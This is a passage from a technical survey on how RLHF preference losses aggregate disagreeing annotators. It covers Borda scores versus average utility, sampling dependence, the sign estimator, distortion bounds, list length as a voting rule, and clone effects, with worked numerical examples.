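Borda scores can rank responses differently from average utility even when every majority agrees with it, so this is not just a matter of a majority overruling a minority. In another example from the paper, 60 per cent of annotators value response A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. B is worth 3 to 90 per cent of annotators, including everyone who likes A, and 1 to the others. C is worth 2 to everyone. The average utilities of A, B and C are 6, 2.8 and 2. Majorities prefer A to B, A to C and B to C, which is the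 same order. But the Borda scores are 0.57, 0.60 and 0.33, so the fit puts B first, by about 0.15. B's 90 per cent win over C outweighs its narrower loss to A.

A simulation in the same paper produced a larger error. Each response was a number $a$ between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, all annotators valued the response at $a$. At 0.8 and above, half valued it at $2a$ and half at zero, so its average utility was still $a$. The learned scores closely followed the Borda scores. The Borda formula gives a response at 0.9 the same score as one at about 0.4, although the response at 0.9 has more than twice the average utility.

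Disagreement can also come from labelling by different standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some labels say which response is more helpful and others say which is less harmful. They relabelled half the data with GPT-3.5 so that the prompt would not reveal which standard applied, then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers. A reward model trained on the harmlessness labels preferred the harmful answer on 3.7 per cent of these prompts, compared with 25.1 per cent for one trained on both kinds of label. The harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, so it was not a usable alternative, but mixing the two standards still produced a compromise between them that nobody had chosen.

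Borda scores and average utilities agree, for all but unusual distributions, if annotators' deviations from the average, like the random errors discussed earlier, have the same distribution for every response and are independent across responses. This is much less plausible for tastes than for careless errors, since someone who dislikes one long answer will probably dislike the next.

### Sampling one response more often can reorder two others

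The Borda score compares a response with whatever else the developer sampled, so the result depends on $\mu$. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with two equally large groups of annotators, whose votes follow the Bradley–Terry model. The developer samples responses 1 and 2 equally often and response 3 only rarely.

| Response | Utility, group 1 | Utility, group 2 | Average | Borda score, response 3 at 2% | Borda score, response 3 at 4% |
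|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.5005 | 0.5020 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 0.5014 | 0.5018 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.4533 | 0.4543 |

Raising the sampling rate of response 3 from 2 to 4 per cent moves response 1 above response 2 in the learned ranking, even though the annotators' preferences stay the same. Response 2 beats response 1 in 50.2 per cent of direct comparisons, but response 1 beats response 3 57.5 per cent of the time, while response 2 does so 52.0 per cent of the time. Once response 3 makes up more than about 3.7 per cent of the sample, the comparisons with it outweigh the direct ones. More data would not help, because these results already assume unlimited data.

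The differences in the table are tiny, and even with equal sampling, response 1 leads by only about 0.07 in the fit. But response 2 leads by 0.5 in average utility, so the fit misses most of a real difference and gets its sign wrong.

Noisier annotators would correct the order. With equal sampling, Shirali and colleagues find that halving the steepness of the choice curve, which makes choices noisier, returns response 2 to first place. The logistic curve is nearly straight for small utility differences and flattens for large ones. Noise brings more of the differences into the straight part, where a preference twice as strong moves the vote about twice as far from an even split.

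In their second example, annotators compare long, medium and short summaries. One third value long at 4, medium at 1 and short at 0. Another third value short at 4, medium at 1 and long at 0. The last third value medium at 1 and the others at 0. Short and long each average 1.33 and medium averages 1, yet medium has the highest Borda score. With Bradley–Terry annotators, medium wins 50.3 per cent of its comparisons with each of the others, so its fitted lead is only 0.01. If the annotators made no errors, it would win two thirds of them and lead by 0.69. The fit therefore favours the summary with the lowest average utility more strongly when these annotators report their preferences more reliably.

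Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys to see how common such reversals might be. They treated the answer options as responses, divided the participants by political leaning, and estimated each group's utilities from its answers. For 306 questions, some change in the sampling distribution altered the Borda ranking, and for 136 it altered the top option. In half of the 306 cases, moving less than 23 per cent of the sampling probability from one option to another was enough to change the ranking. These results suggest that the problem can arise without contrived numbers, but they are weak evidence of how often it affects preference datasets, because the utilities come from a choice model and a survey option is not a chatbot's answer.

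Language models often produce the same answer in many wordings, and every paraphrase of response 3 adds to its share of the sample. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies nearest to it, and each pair by the product of its two responses' weights. Near-duplicates then split one weight between them. The guarantee assumes that annotators' preferences vary smoothly with distance in this space. The developer must also choose how to measure distance, and that choice can affect the ranking just as the sampling rates did.

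### Why average utility, and why anonymous votes hide it

Shirali and colleagues argue that a weighted average is the only sensible way to combine the utilities of different groups. They start from the fact that adding the same constant to a group's utilities for every response doesn't change the group's choices. The combined ranking therefore shouldn't change either.

For example, suppose one group values A at 1 and B at 3, and another values A at 5 and B at 2. A rule that maximises the lowest utility picks B, whose lowest utility is 2, over A, whose lowest is 1. Adding 5 to both of the first group's utilities makes them 6 and 8, and the same rule now picks A. Multiplying the groups' utilities also switches the choice, from B (6 to 5) to A (30 to 16). Adding the groups' utilities favours A both times. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, only affine rules (weighted sums plus a constant)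 pass this test, and it treats equal weights for equal numbers of people as the natural choice. The theorem doesn't apply to Borda scores because they also use the utilities of other responses.

The argument addresses the zero point of each person's utility scale but not the unit, which under the Bradley–Terry model depends on the size of that person's errors. If two people have equally strong preferences but one makes errors half as large, that person counts twice as much in the average. Equal weights therefore treat people equally only if they are equally error-prone, or if the developer has some other way to compare their units.

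The votes don't determine the annotators' average utility. In the earlier example, where none of the three annotators made errors, they would have cast the same votes if their preferences had been equally strong. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can recover the average from such votes alone.

An annotator's rate of random errors reveals how strong their preference is, but that rate can't be measured when votes are anonymous and can't be linked to annotators. Suppose annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, 10 per cent of them prefer A by 5, and the rest prefer B by 0.22. The vote is even, and average utility favours A by 0.30. In a second population with A and B swapped, the vote is also even, but average utility favours B by 0.30. No algorithm could tell these populations apart, however many votes it had. Shirali and colleagues prove this impossibility for any continuous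 model of choice with at least two responses and two groups. Halpern and colleagues note that a linear choice curve is an exception, because the vote share then depends only on the average utility difference.

### A consistent loss that discards disagreement

Average utility becomes recoverable if the developer knows which group each annotator belongs to. Shirali and colleagues consider a dataset in which one member of every group labels every pair. Let there be $m$ equally large groups, and let $\Delta_g$ be group $g$'s utility for A minus its utility for B. If the votes are independent and follow the Bradley–Terry model,

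$$\frac{P(\text{all prefer A})}{P(\text{all prefer B})}=\prod_{g}\frac{\sigma(\Delta_g)}{\sigma(-\Delta_g)}=e^{\sum_g\Delta_g}.$$

Among the unanimous pairs, the log-odds of A are $m$ times the average utility difference. The logistic loss recovers average utility if it uses only these pairs and multiplies the score difference by $m$.

The loss requires a lot of data when groups disagree strongly, as groups 1 and 2 do about responses 1 and 2 in the earlier example. Out of 10,000 doubly labelled comparisons between these responses, the groups would agree on response 2 about 67 times and on response 1 about 25 times. The ratio of these counts gives the right answer, but the loss discards more than 99 per cent of the comparisons.

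The paper proves that with more than three groups and Bradley–Terry votes, any consistent loss applied directly to the policy must ignore every pair on which the groups disagree. The theorem covers losses that, like DPO, depend on the prompt and the responses only through the policy's and the reference model's probabilities. It doesn't cover training a reward model for each group, averaging their scores, and using the average to label new data for DPO. That method uses every vote but requires several reward models. A less demanding approximation needs only pairs of votes from the same annotator, which a later section discusses.

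In a test with three simulated groups, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts, the unanimous-pairs loss raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6 to 93.9 per cent, and DPO's from 67.4 to 71.7 per cent. But the team redrew the three votes on each pair until they were unanimous, so the new loss had as many training pairs as the old one. With a fixed number of votes, it would have had fewer pairs, and its advantage might have been smaller or absent.

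### How the fit weighs confident annotators

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, ask whose preferences the logistic fit overweights. They describe a response by a list of features, and annotator $i$ by a vector $\theta_i$ that says how much each feature is worth to that person. If $x$ is the difference between two responses' features, the annotator prefers the first with probability $\sigma(x^\top\theta_i)$. The best single vector $\hat\theta$ satisfies

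$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(x^\top\hat\theta)\,x\big]=\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[\sigma(x^\top\theta_i)\,x\big].$$

Suppose $x$ has a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$. Stein's lemma, a form of integration by parts, then turns $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(x^\top\theta)\,x]$ into $\Sigma\,\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma'(x^\top\theta)]$. Applying it to both sides and cancelling $\Sigma$ gives

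$$\hat\theta\ \propto\ \mathbb{E}_i\big[w_i\theta_i\big],\qquad w_i=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma'(x^\top\theta_i)\big].$$

The derivative $\sigma'=\sigma(1-\sigma)$ is the variance of a yes-or-no vote, so the weight $w_i$ is the average variance of annotator $i$'s votes. Annotators with strong preferences vote more predictably, so they get less weight.

The formula implies that annotators' influence levels off as their preferences get stronger, whereas Aouad and colleagues conclude that the fit ignores the annotators with the strongest preferences in the limit. As $\theta_i$ grows, $w_i$ shrinks in inverse proportion to the length of $\theta_i$, so the product $w_i\theta_i$ approaches a nonzero limit. Influence is bounded because each comparison gives an annotator only one vote, however strongly they feel. With independent features of variance 1, an annotator with a $\theta$ of length 10 has about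 1.9 times the influence of one with a $\theta$ of length 1, while average utility would require ten times.

### The sign estimator

Their remedy is to minimise the share of comparisons that the scores order wrongly, which is the target loss of the earlier sections, without a convex surrogate. They call this the sign estimator because it uses only the sign of each score difference:

$$\hat s\in\arg\max_s\ \mathbb{E}\big[v\,\mathrm{sign}(s_A-s_B)\big],$$

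where $v$ is 1 if the annotator prefers A and −1 if not. This loss is flat and NP-hard to minimise in general, so they replace the sign with a smooth curve that becomes steeper during training.

The estimator follows majorities, so it recovers average utility only where majorities do. A symmetry assumption guarantees that. Let $t$ be the average utility difference between A and B and $e$ an annotator's deviation from it, and suppose that $e$ and $-e$ have the same distribution. The share of annotators who prefer A is

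$$g(t)=\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(t+e)\big].$$

The function $g(t)$ rises with $t$, and $g(0)=\tfrac12$ by symmetry, so a majority prefers A exactly when A has the higher average utility. The paper states the assumption for each response separately, but it must hold for the difference between two responses for the proof to work. The assumption holds when the vectors $\theta_i$ have a Gaussian distribution, a model of tastes that many economists use.

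Symmetry means that for every group that values A over B by more than the average, an equally large group is below the average by the same amount. This rules out a mild majority opposed by an intense minority, which is the reason to distinguish average utility from a majority vote.

The paper's own example of the logistic loss going wrong has this form. Most annotators value an option at 1 more than the alternative, and the others value it at $M$ less. With 70 per cent in the first group and $M=10$, the option's average utility is 2.3 lower than the alternative's, but it still gets 51.2 per cent of votes because $0.7\times\sigma(1)$ exceeds one half. The logistic fit and the sign estimator both pick the option, because both methods always follow the majority when there are only two responses. The symmetry assumption fails here, since deviations from the average are +3.3 for 70 per cent of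 annotators and −7.7 for the other 30 per cent.

The sign estimator can still do better with three or more responses. In the example where A, B and C had average utilities of 6, 2.8 and 2, tastes are not symmetric either, but the estimator would rank the responses correctly because the majority in each pair prefers the one with the higher average utility.

It also loses information about the size of differences. With unrestricted scores, it recovers only a ranking. If utilities are linear in the features, it recovers the direction of the average vector but not its length, though a developer can compensate for the missing length by tuning the KL penalty. The error in the estimated direction shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for a typical estimator, whose error shrinks with the square root.

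Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated personas, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini played each persona and estimated how likely that person would be to prefer one response to the other in 43,834 pairs. The team fitted a utility vector to each persona and treated the average of the 200 vectors as the truth.

| Spread of tastes | Angle from the truth, logistic | Angle, sign estimator | Pairs misordered, logistic | Pairs misordered, sign estimator |
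|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 63° | 42° | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Scaled up, factor 12 | 74° | 50° | 18.2% | 11.2% |

The paper's introduction reports the first row as an improvement from 63 to 41 degrees in the angle and from 12 to 8 per cent in misordered pairs. The share of misordered pairs is more informative than the angle, which also counts features on which the responses hardly differ. The personas did not satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly, so the improvement does not require the assumption to hold exactly. Sorting annotators into two groups and fitting a reward model to each did better than the logistic loss but not better than the sign estimator.

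These results are encouraging, but a language model imitating survey respondents may produce milder and more regular disagreement than real people do. Two personas' probabilities for the same pair differed by only 10 percentage points on average. A later version of *The Sign Estimator* also reports more accurate predictions of votes in datasets of real human feedback, but those datasets do not contain average utility, so they can't show whether the method recovers it.

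### How much utility can be lost

If average utility is out of reach, a guarantee of coming close to it would still be useful. Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by distortion, the highest achievable average utility divided by what a method achieves, in the worst case over populations. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that an annotator prefers A to B with probability $\sigma(k(u_A-u_B))$, where a larger $k$ means fewer errors. With one comparison per annotator, no method can guarantee a distortion below

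$$c(k)=\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

when there are many responses. If annotators choose the worst possible response over the best 1 per cent of the time, $k$ is about 4.6 and $c(k)$ is about 2.34. So even the best method could end up with only 43 per cent of the achievable average utility.

The number $c(k)$ is the slope of the choice curve at zero divided by its average slope between 0 and the largest possible utility difference. It measures how much more a slight preference moves the vote, per unit of utility, than the strongest preference does. The proof uses this difference to construct a population. For example, with $k=4.6$, suppose 2.3 per cent of annotators value A at 1 and everything else at 0, and the rest value A at 0 and everything else at 0.01. Every comparison then splits evenly, even though A's average utility is 0.023 and that of each other response is 0.0098.

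The logistic loss has a weaker guarantee. Without a KL limit, the policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion is then at most $c(k)^2$, or about 5.5 in the example. They also prove that for large $k$ it can be about $k$, twice the unavoidable minimum. Nash methods, covered in a later section, achieve a distortion of $c(k)$.

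Limiting how far the policy may move from the reference model can make the logistic loss's worst-case distortion grow exponentially with $k$. Suppose C makes up 99.9 per cent of the responses in the comparison data, but the reference model almost never produces it, so the policy can only choose between A and B. Suppose also that 96.5 per cent of annotators value C at 1, A at 0.22 and B at 0, while the others value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. Against C, B wins 4.4 per cent of the time and A wins 4.3 per cent. Because nearly all comparisons involving A or B are against C, B gets the higher score, although A's average utility is six times as high. If the developer also draws the pairs in a correlated way, no function of $k$ bounds the distortion.

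These are worst cases. Gölz and colleagues leave open how the logistic loss performs when the comparison data come from the reference model. That case is more reassuring, because the policy then chooses among responses that annotators compared often.

As $k$ grows, the annotators' errors disappear and $c(k)$ grows without limit. Perfectly accurate comparisons are the worst kind in this respect, because slight and strong preferences produce the same vote. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, find a similar limit even when all annotators agree. They treat preference tuning as choosing which already-learned skill a model applies to each prompt. Because the model cannot tell all prompts apart, one choice has to serve many of them, and the preferences on each prompt act as votes on the skills. Even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, any algorithm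 can fall short of the best achievable utility by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of skills. This quantifies the problem Whitfill and Slocum raised, that preference directions don't settle trade-offs between prompts.

A version of their example has three prompts and three strategies. Strategy A is worth 1, 1 and 0 on the three prompts, B is worth 0, 0 and 1, and C is worth 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. C has the highest total, 2.6 against 2 for A and 1 for B, but A has the highest Borda score because it ranks first on two prompts, while C ranks second on all three.

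### Is the Borda score a reasonable compromise?

Critics often say that Borda scores favour bland responses, as they do in the summary example. But in the example from Zhao and colleagues, the compromise does not get the highest Borda score, even though it is nearly as good as the best strategy on all three prompts. The Borda score treats a rank of second the same whether it means almost as good as the best or almost as bad as the worst.

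Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda score favourably, as a measure of how broadly acceptable a response is. Responses that do reasonably well against many alternatives score higher, and those that divide annotators score lower. With unrestricted scores, the ranking also respects unanimity, so if everyone prefers A to B, A ranks higher. These properties are attractive for a chatbot that gives everybody the same answer.

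Limiting the influence of strong preferences can also be a safeguard. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who otherwise emphasise the harm to low-income students, warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. If average utility were the criterion, a small group with very large utilities could decide the outcome, and a developer has no independent way to check whether those utilities are comparable with everyone else's.

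There is also a technical argument for the Borda rule. A scoring rule awards points for each position in an annotator's ranking, and the Borda rule spaces those points evenly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it is the only scoring rule a developer can apply using just the share of votes in each pair. Suppose one annotator ranks B, A, C and another ranks C, A, B. Every pair is tied. If they ranked A, B, C and C, B, A instead, every pair would still be tied, but B would be in the middle instead of A. A rule that gave the middle position more or less than the average of the other two would have to score these cases differently, but a developer couldn't distinguish them from the pairwise votes. Rules based on majorities can still be applied to those votes, so this argument favors Borda only over other scoring rules.

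Annotators can exploit the rule. Someone who likes A best and B almost as much can help A by voting against B in every comparison, even against responses that are plainly worse. This may matter little for paid contractors, but it matters more if a company collects votes from its users, who have a stake in the result.

The logistic fit's dependence on sampling is harder to defend than its insensitivity to strong preferences. A developer might have good reasons to value broad acceptability over average utility. But the fit measures acceptability relative to whatever responses the developer happened to sample, and nobody chose those to represent the alternatives that matter to users. Reweighting the comparisons towards a deliberately chosen set of alternatives would at least make the comparison set explicit, provided the data contain enough comparisons with each alternative.

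## Does showing annotators more responses change which one wins?

Showing annotators more responses can change which one wins if they only pick their favourite. The number of responses shown then determines how much an annotator's second or third choice counts, so choosing that number amounts to choosing a voting rule. If annotators rank the whole list and the developer splits each ranking into all its pairs, as InstructGPT's developers did, the fitted utilities follow Borda scores however long the list is. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes loss functions in general as implicit rules for combining preferences.

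### Best-of-K picks as a voting rule

Suppose a prompt has $m$ responses, and each annotator has a strict order of preference over them. The developer shows each annotator $K$ responses drawn uniformly at random, and the annotator picks the best. Write $P(y\mid S)$ for the share of annotators who pick $y$ from list $S$. The softmax loss, which is the Plackett–Luce likelihood of the first choice alone, is

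$$L=-\sum_{|S|=K}\ \sum_{y\in S}P(y\mid S)\,\log\frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_{z\in S}e^{s_z}}.$$

At the minimum the slope in each score is zero, which gives

$$\sum_{S\ni y}\frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_{z\in S}e^{s_z}}=\sum_{S\ni y}P(y\mid S).$$

The right side measures how often annotators pick $y$, and the left side is how often the scores predict they will. The higher-scored of two responses has the higher predicted frequency, because it has a better predicted chance of being picked on every list that contains both and on every list where it replaces the other. The fit therefore ranks responses by how often annotators pick them.

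An annotator who ranks $y$ in position $r$ picks it exactly when the other $K-1$ responses on the list all come from the $m-r$ that this annotator ranks lower. Among the lists that contain $y$, the chance of this is

$$\binom{m-r}{K-1}\Big/\binom{m-1}{K-1}.$$

With $K=2$ this is $(m-r)/(m-1)$, which is the Borda rule. With $K=m$ it is 1 for a first place and 0 for anything else, which is plurality, the rule in most ordinary elections. With nine responses in all, the chances are:

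| Annotator's rank | $K=2$ | $K=4$ | $K=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 88% | 63% | 0% |
| 3 | 75% | 36% | 0% |
| 5 | 50% | 7% | 0% |
| 9 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

*Comparing Election Methods Where Each Voter Ranks Only Few Candidates* (Bentert and Skowron, 2019) proves a more general version of this formula, which allows points for any position on the short list. The paper is about elections, but the zero-slope condition above connects its result to training losses.

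Analyzing the same lists differently would not remove the restriction. In *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes*, Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz (2024) identified exactly which scoring rules a developer can compute from lists of a given size. From pairs, the developer can compute only Borda. Computing plurality requires lists of all $m$ responses, and even complete rankings of every list of $m-1$ are not enough. The proof constructs $m$ populations that answer identically on all the shorter lists but each have a different plurality winner, so in the worst case no method can do better than a random guess.

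A language model has a practically unlimited pool of responses, so annotators can't compare them all, as true plurality would require. The chance above then becomes $F^{K-1}$, where $F$ is the share of the pool that the annotator ranks below the response. Longer lists favour responses that some people love over responses that everybody finds acceptable. Suppose every annotator puts X at the 50th percentile, while 40 per cent put Y at the 90th and the rest put it at the 10th. With pairs, the average chance of being chosen is 0.50 for X and 0.42 for Y, so X wins. With lists of three, it is 0.25 for X and 0.33 for Y, so Y wins.

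Showing annotators more responses can move the result closer to average utility or further from it. In the previous section's example, 60 per cent of annotators valued A at 10 and the others valued it at zero. Pairwise comparisons ranked B first, although A's average utility was more than twice as high. Best-of-three picks would rank A first, because 60 per cent of annotators would pick it. But if annotators' utilities for X and Y equalled the responses' percentiles, pairwise comparisons would favour the one with the higher average utility, while best-of-three picks would not.

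The formula also assumes that an annotator's judgment of a response does not depend on the other responses on the list. People do not always judge this way, as a later section explains.

### One set of votes, different winners

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red, green, blue, and three rank blue, red, green. Blue is the Condorcet winner because it beats each other colour head-to-head, by three votes to two. But all five people prefer red to green, so when each person's pairwise preferences are counted, red has seven wins, blue has six and green has two.

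With unlimited data in these proportions and all pairs equally common, the losses give these scores, with blue set to zero:

| Loss | Red | Green | Blue | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise logistic (DPO) | 0.31 | −1.24 | 0 | Red |
| Pairwise squared (IPO) | 0.13 | −0.53 | 0 | Red |
| Pairwise hinge (SLiC) | 0 | −1 | 0 | Red and blue tie |
| Softmax, best of three | −0.41 | Falls without limit | 0 | Blue |
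| Plackett–Luce, full rankings | 0.49 | −0.80 | 0 | Red |

The logistic and squared losses put red first because its unanimous win over green outweighs its narrow loss to blue. Nobody picks green as the best of three, so those picks contain no information about it, and blue wins by $\log(3/2)$. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* notes that many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting, treating the minority as noise. Doing so here would also put blue first.

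The Plackett–Luce fit gives red, blue and green weights $e^s$ of about 0.53, 0.32 and 0.15, scaled to sum to one. It uses the same first choices as the best-of-three loss, but it also treats each second place as a choice between the two remaining colours. Red wins all three of the second-place choices in which it is an option and blue loses both of its own, which outweighs blue's lead in first places.

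It would be natural to ask how many points this loss gives for a second place, but no fixed number exists. Let $f$ be the number of first places a response gets from $N$ annotators, $g$ the number of second places, and $w$ its weight. With three responses, the best fit satisfies

$$\frac{f_A+g_A}{w_A}=N+\frac{f_B}{1-w_B}+\frac{f_C}{1-w_C},$$

and similar equations for B and C. Setting $w_A=w_B=w$ and subtracting B's equation from A's shows that the two tie when

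$$(f_A-f_B)+(1-w)(g_A-g_B)=0.$$

So a second place is worth $1-w$ of a first place, and $w$ depends on C. If C is very unpopular, A and B share nearly all the weight, $w$ is close to one half, and a second place counts about half as much as a first, as under Borda. If C is very popular, $w$ is small and a second place counts almost as much as a first. Coming behind a very popular response is weak evidence against A or B, so the fit depends more on which of them comes last.

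Two groups of nine annotators show the effect:

| Ranking | Annotators, C popular | Annotators, C unpopular |
|---|---|---|
| B, A, C | 2 | 5 |
| A, B, C | 0 | 3 |
| C, A, B | 4 | 1 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 0 |
| Fitted weights of A and B | 0.20 and 0.19 | 0.44 and 0.52 |

In both groups, A has two fewer first places than B and three more second places. Any rule that gives a fixed number of points for each position would therefore order A and B the same way in both groups, but the Plackett–Luce fit puts A ahead in one and B ahead in the other. With four or more responses, the fit also depends on which responses tend to appear together at the top of a ranking.

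The colour rankings do not determine which colour has the highest average utility, so none of these losses can recover it. Both sets of ratings below fit the rankings.

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set, two annotators | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| First set, three annotators | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| **Average** | **0.94** | **0.20** | **0.60** |
| Second set, two annotators | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Second set, three annotators | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
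| **Average** | **0.46** | **0.36** | **0.92** |

Squared-error regression on the ratings would rank red first in one case and blue first in the other. The rankings alone show only that red's average rating is higher than green's, because everyone prefers red to green.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Without green, blue would beat red by three votes to two under every loss in the table. Adding green doesn't change how anyone ranks red against blue, but it puts red first under three of the losses. Maura-Rivero and colleagues count this as a failure of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). In Kenneth Arrow's version, IIA requires that a group's ranking of two options depend only on how its members rank those two.

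The psychologist Duncan Luce used the name for a condition on choice probabilities. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, write it as

$$\frac{P(y\mid S)}{P(z\mid S)}=\frac{P(y\mid S')}{P(z\mid S')}$$

for any two lists $S$ and $S'$ that contain both $y$ and $z$. The Plackett–Luce model always satisfies Luce's condition. Fitting it to people who disagree can still produce a ranking that violates Arrow's.

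Whether green is irrelevant depends on why the five people disagree. If they share one utility and make random errors, green is useful evidence, because red beat it five times out of five and blue beat it only three times. Using it in the pairwise logistic loss is then justified. If they make no errors but have different tastes, their votes on green are not evidence of whether each person prefers red or blue. At most, they are weak evidence of how strong that preference is, since two people placed green between the other colours. Arrow also proved that with three or more options, no voting rule can satisfy both his condition and a few other basic requirements, so violating his condition is not enough to rule out a loss.

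### Duplicated responses

Green is next to red in every ranking. Voting theorists call such options clones. This example shows a well-known problem with clones under the Borda rule, where an option gains points by ranking above a slightly worse copy of itself. Under plurality, clones usually have the opposite effect, splitting the original's votes. The length of the list therefore also affects whether duplicates help or hurt the original.

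Xu and colleagues study vote splitting. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators like one kind of response and 40 per cent like another, and annotators choose at random between responses of the kind they like. With one response of each kind, fitting the softmax loss gives the popular kind a score 0.41 higher. If the list has a second response of the popular kind, those two responses get 30 per cent of the picks each and the other gets 40 per cent. Fitting the loss then gives the less popular kind a score higher by $\log(4/3)$, or 0.29.

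They also find the general condition. Let $p$ be the share of annotators who prefer the majority's kind, and $\zeta$ the share of sampled responses that are of that kind. With $K$ responses per list, the fit favours the minority's kind if

$$p<\frac{\zeta-\zeta^K}{1-\zeta^K-(1-\zeta)^K}.$$

The threshold on the right side is the average share of the list that belongs to the majority's kind, among lists containing both kinds. For pairs it is always one half, so the majority wins. If $\zeta$ is 0.8, it is 0.60 for lists of three, 0.66 for lists of four and 0.77 for lists of nine. A kind of response that 65 per cent of annotators prefer would then win with lists of three and lose with lists of four. The threshold is higher if the model already produces mostly popular responses, so the fit can undo what earlier training got right. If the two kinds are equally common, the threshold is one half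 for every $K$, so longer lists do harm here only when one kind has more duplicates than the other.

Xu and colleagues tested this on one prompt, which asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 supplied concise answers and GPT-4 supplied more informative ones. GPT-4 also acted as the annotator and was told to prefer an informative answer 70 per cent of the time and a concise one otherwise. A reward model trained on 800 pairs, each with one answer from each model, chose the preferred answer in about 70 per cent of test pairs. With three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer per list, its accuracy fell below 50 per cent. This happened because the three GPT-4 answers split 70 per cent of the picks, so each got about 23 per cent, less than the 30 per cent for the GPT-3.5 answer. We can't tell from one prompt and a simulated annotator how often this happens in practice.

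Converting each pick into several pairwise comparisons, which they suggest might be more robust, would not help here. Of 100 annotators, 30 pick the concise answer over three informative ones, which gives it 90 wins. The other 70 each pick one informative answer, which gives the concise answer only 70 losses. Full rankings would solve the problem, because those 70 annotators would rank all three informative answers above the concise one, giving it 210 losses against 90 wins.

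Duplicates can also distort pairwise training if the score is the policy's log-probability without the reference model's subtracted. Xu and colleagues consider 10 phrasings of an idea that 60 per cent of people prefer and 100 phrasings of a rival idea. Training makes each phrasing of the preferred idea 1.5 times as likely as each phrasing of the rival, so the policy produces the preferred idea only 15/115, or 13 per cent, of the time. They expect this to favour long answers, which can be phrased in more ways. DPO avoids this particular problem because its score is relative to the reference model.

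Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) introduced the reweighting method from the previous section, which makes near-duplicates share one weight, in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*. They call a method robust if adding a response close enough to an existing one barely changes the scores. They prove that the usual logistic fit with a penalty on large scores is not robust, and that the weighted version is. In a case study where language models annotated answers to a single prompt, adding near-duplicates changed the standard scores significantly more than the weighted ones.

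The guarantee's smoothness assumption requires annotators to be nearly indifferent between close copies. A copy with a spelling mistake can violate this assumption, since nearly everyone prefers the original. If green is such a copy of red, reweighting gives red and green a quarter of the weight each and blue a half. Red's weighted Borda score is then 0.575 and blue's 0.55, so red still wins. Anyone who can add flawed copies of a response to the comparisons can raise that response's score this way. Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which is unaffected by clones and would choose blue here.

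### Ranked Choice Preference Optimization

Tang and Feng train policies directly on single-best picks and top-$k$ lists. Their method, Ranked Choice Preference Optimization, puts DPO's implicit reward into the likelihood of a ranked choice model. One of the two models they try, the multinomial logit, gives the softmax loss for single-best picks and a Plackett–Luce likelihood that stops after $k$ choices for top-$k$ lists.

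The other, called Mallows-RMJ, assumes that there is one central ranking and that annotators deviate from it at random. From a list $S$ of $K$ responses, they pick $y$ with probability

$$P(y\mid S)=\frac{\phi^{\,d(y,S)}}{1+\phi+\dots+\phi^{K-1}},$$

where $d(y,S)$ is the number of responses on the list that the central ranking puts above $y$, and $\phi$, between 0 and 1, sets the amount of noise. With $\phi=0.5$ and three responses, the probabilities are 57, 29 and 14 per cent. Only the order matters, so this model has no utility differences to recover.

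Its loss counts the responses on the list that score higher than the one the annotator picked:

$$-\log\phi(x)\sum_{i\ne w}\mathbf{1}[s_w<s_i],$$

where $w$ is the pick. The factor in front gives more weight to prompts with less noise, which Tang and Feng estimate from how predictable the language model's own output is. With pairs, this is the target loss from the earlier sections, the number of misordered pairs, and it puts blue first in the colour example. If every list contains all $m$ responses, the best order instead sorts them by first places. The length of the list thus selects a voting rule here too, but the range runs from fewest misordered pairs to plurality and not from Borda to plurality.

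Training replaces the jump in the loss with a logistic curve, $\sigma(s_i-s_w)$. This does not change the best order, because the smoothed loss equals the average number of errors over random Plackett–Luce rankings drawn from the scores, and that average cannot be lower than the best single ranking's error count. However, minimizing the smoothed loss pushes the scores apart without limit.

Tang and Feng generated several responses to each prompt in the UltraFeedback dataset and had a reward model rank them. They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. GPT-4.1-mini compared the resulting answers with GPT-4-Turbo's on the 805 questions in AlpacaEval 2, and with GPT-4's on the 500 technical problems in Arena-Hard. The length-controlled figure adjusts for answer length.

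| Loss | Feedback | AlpacaEval wins | Length-controlled | Arena-Hard wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | Pairs | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% |
| Multinomial logit | Single best | 48.1% | 41.3% | 35.6% |
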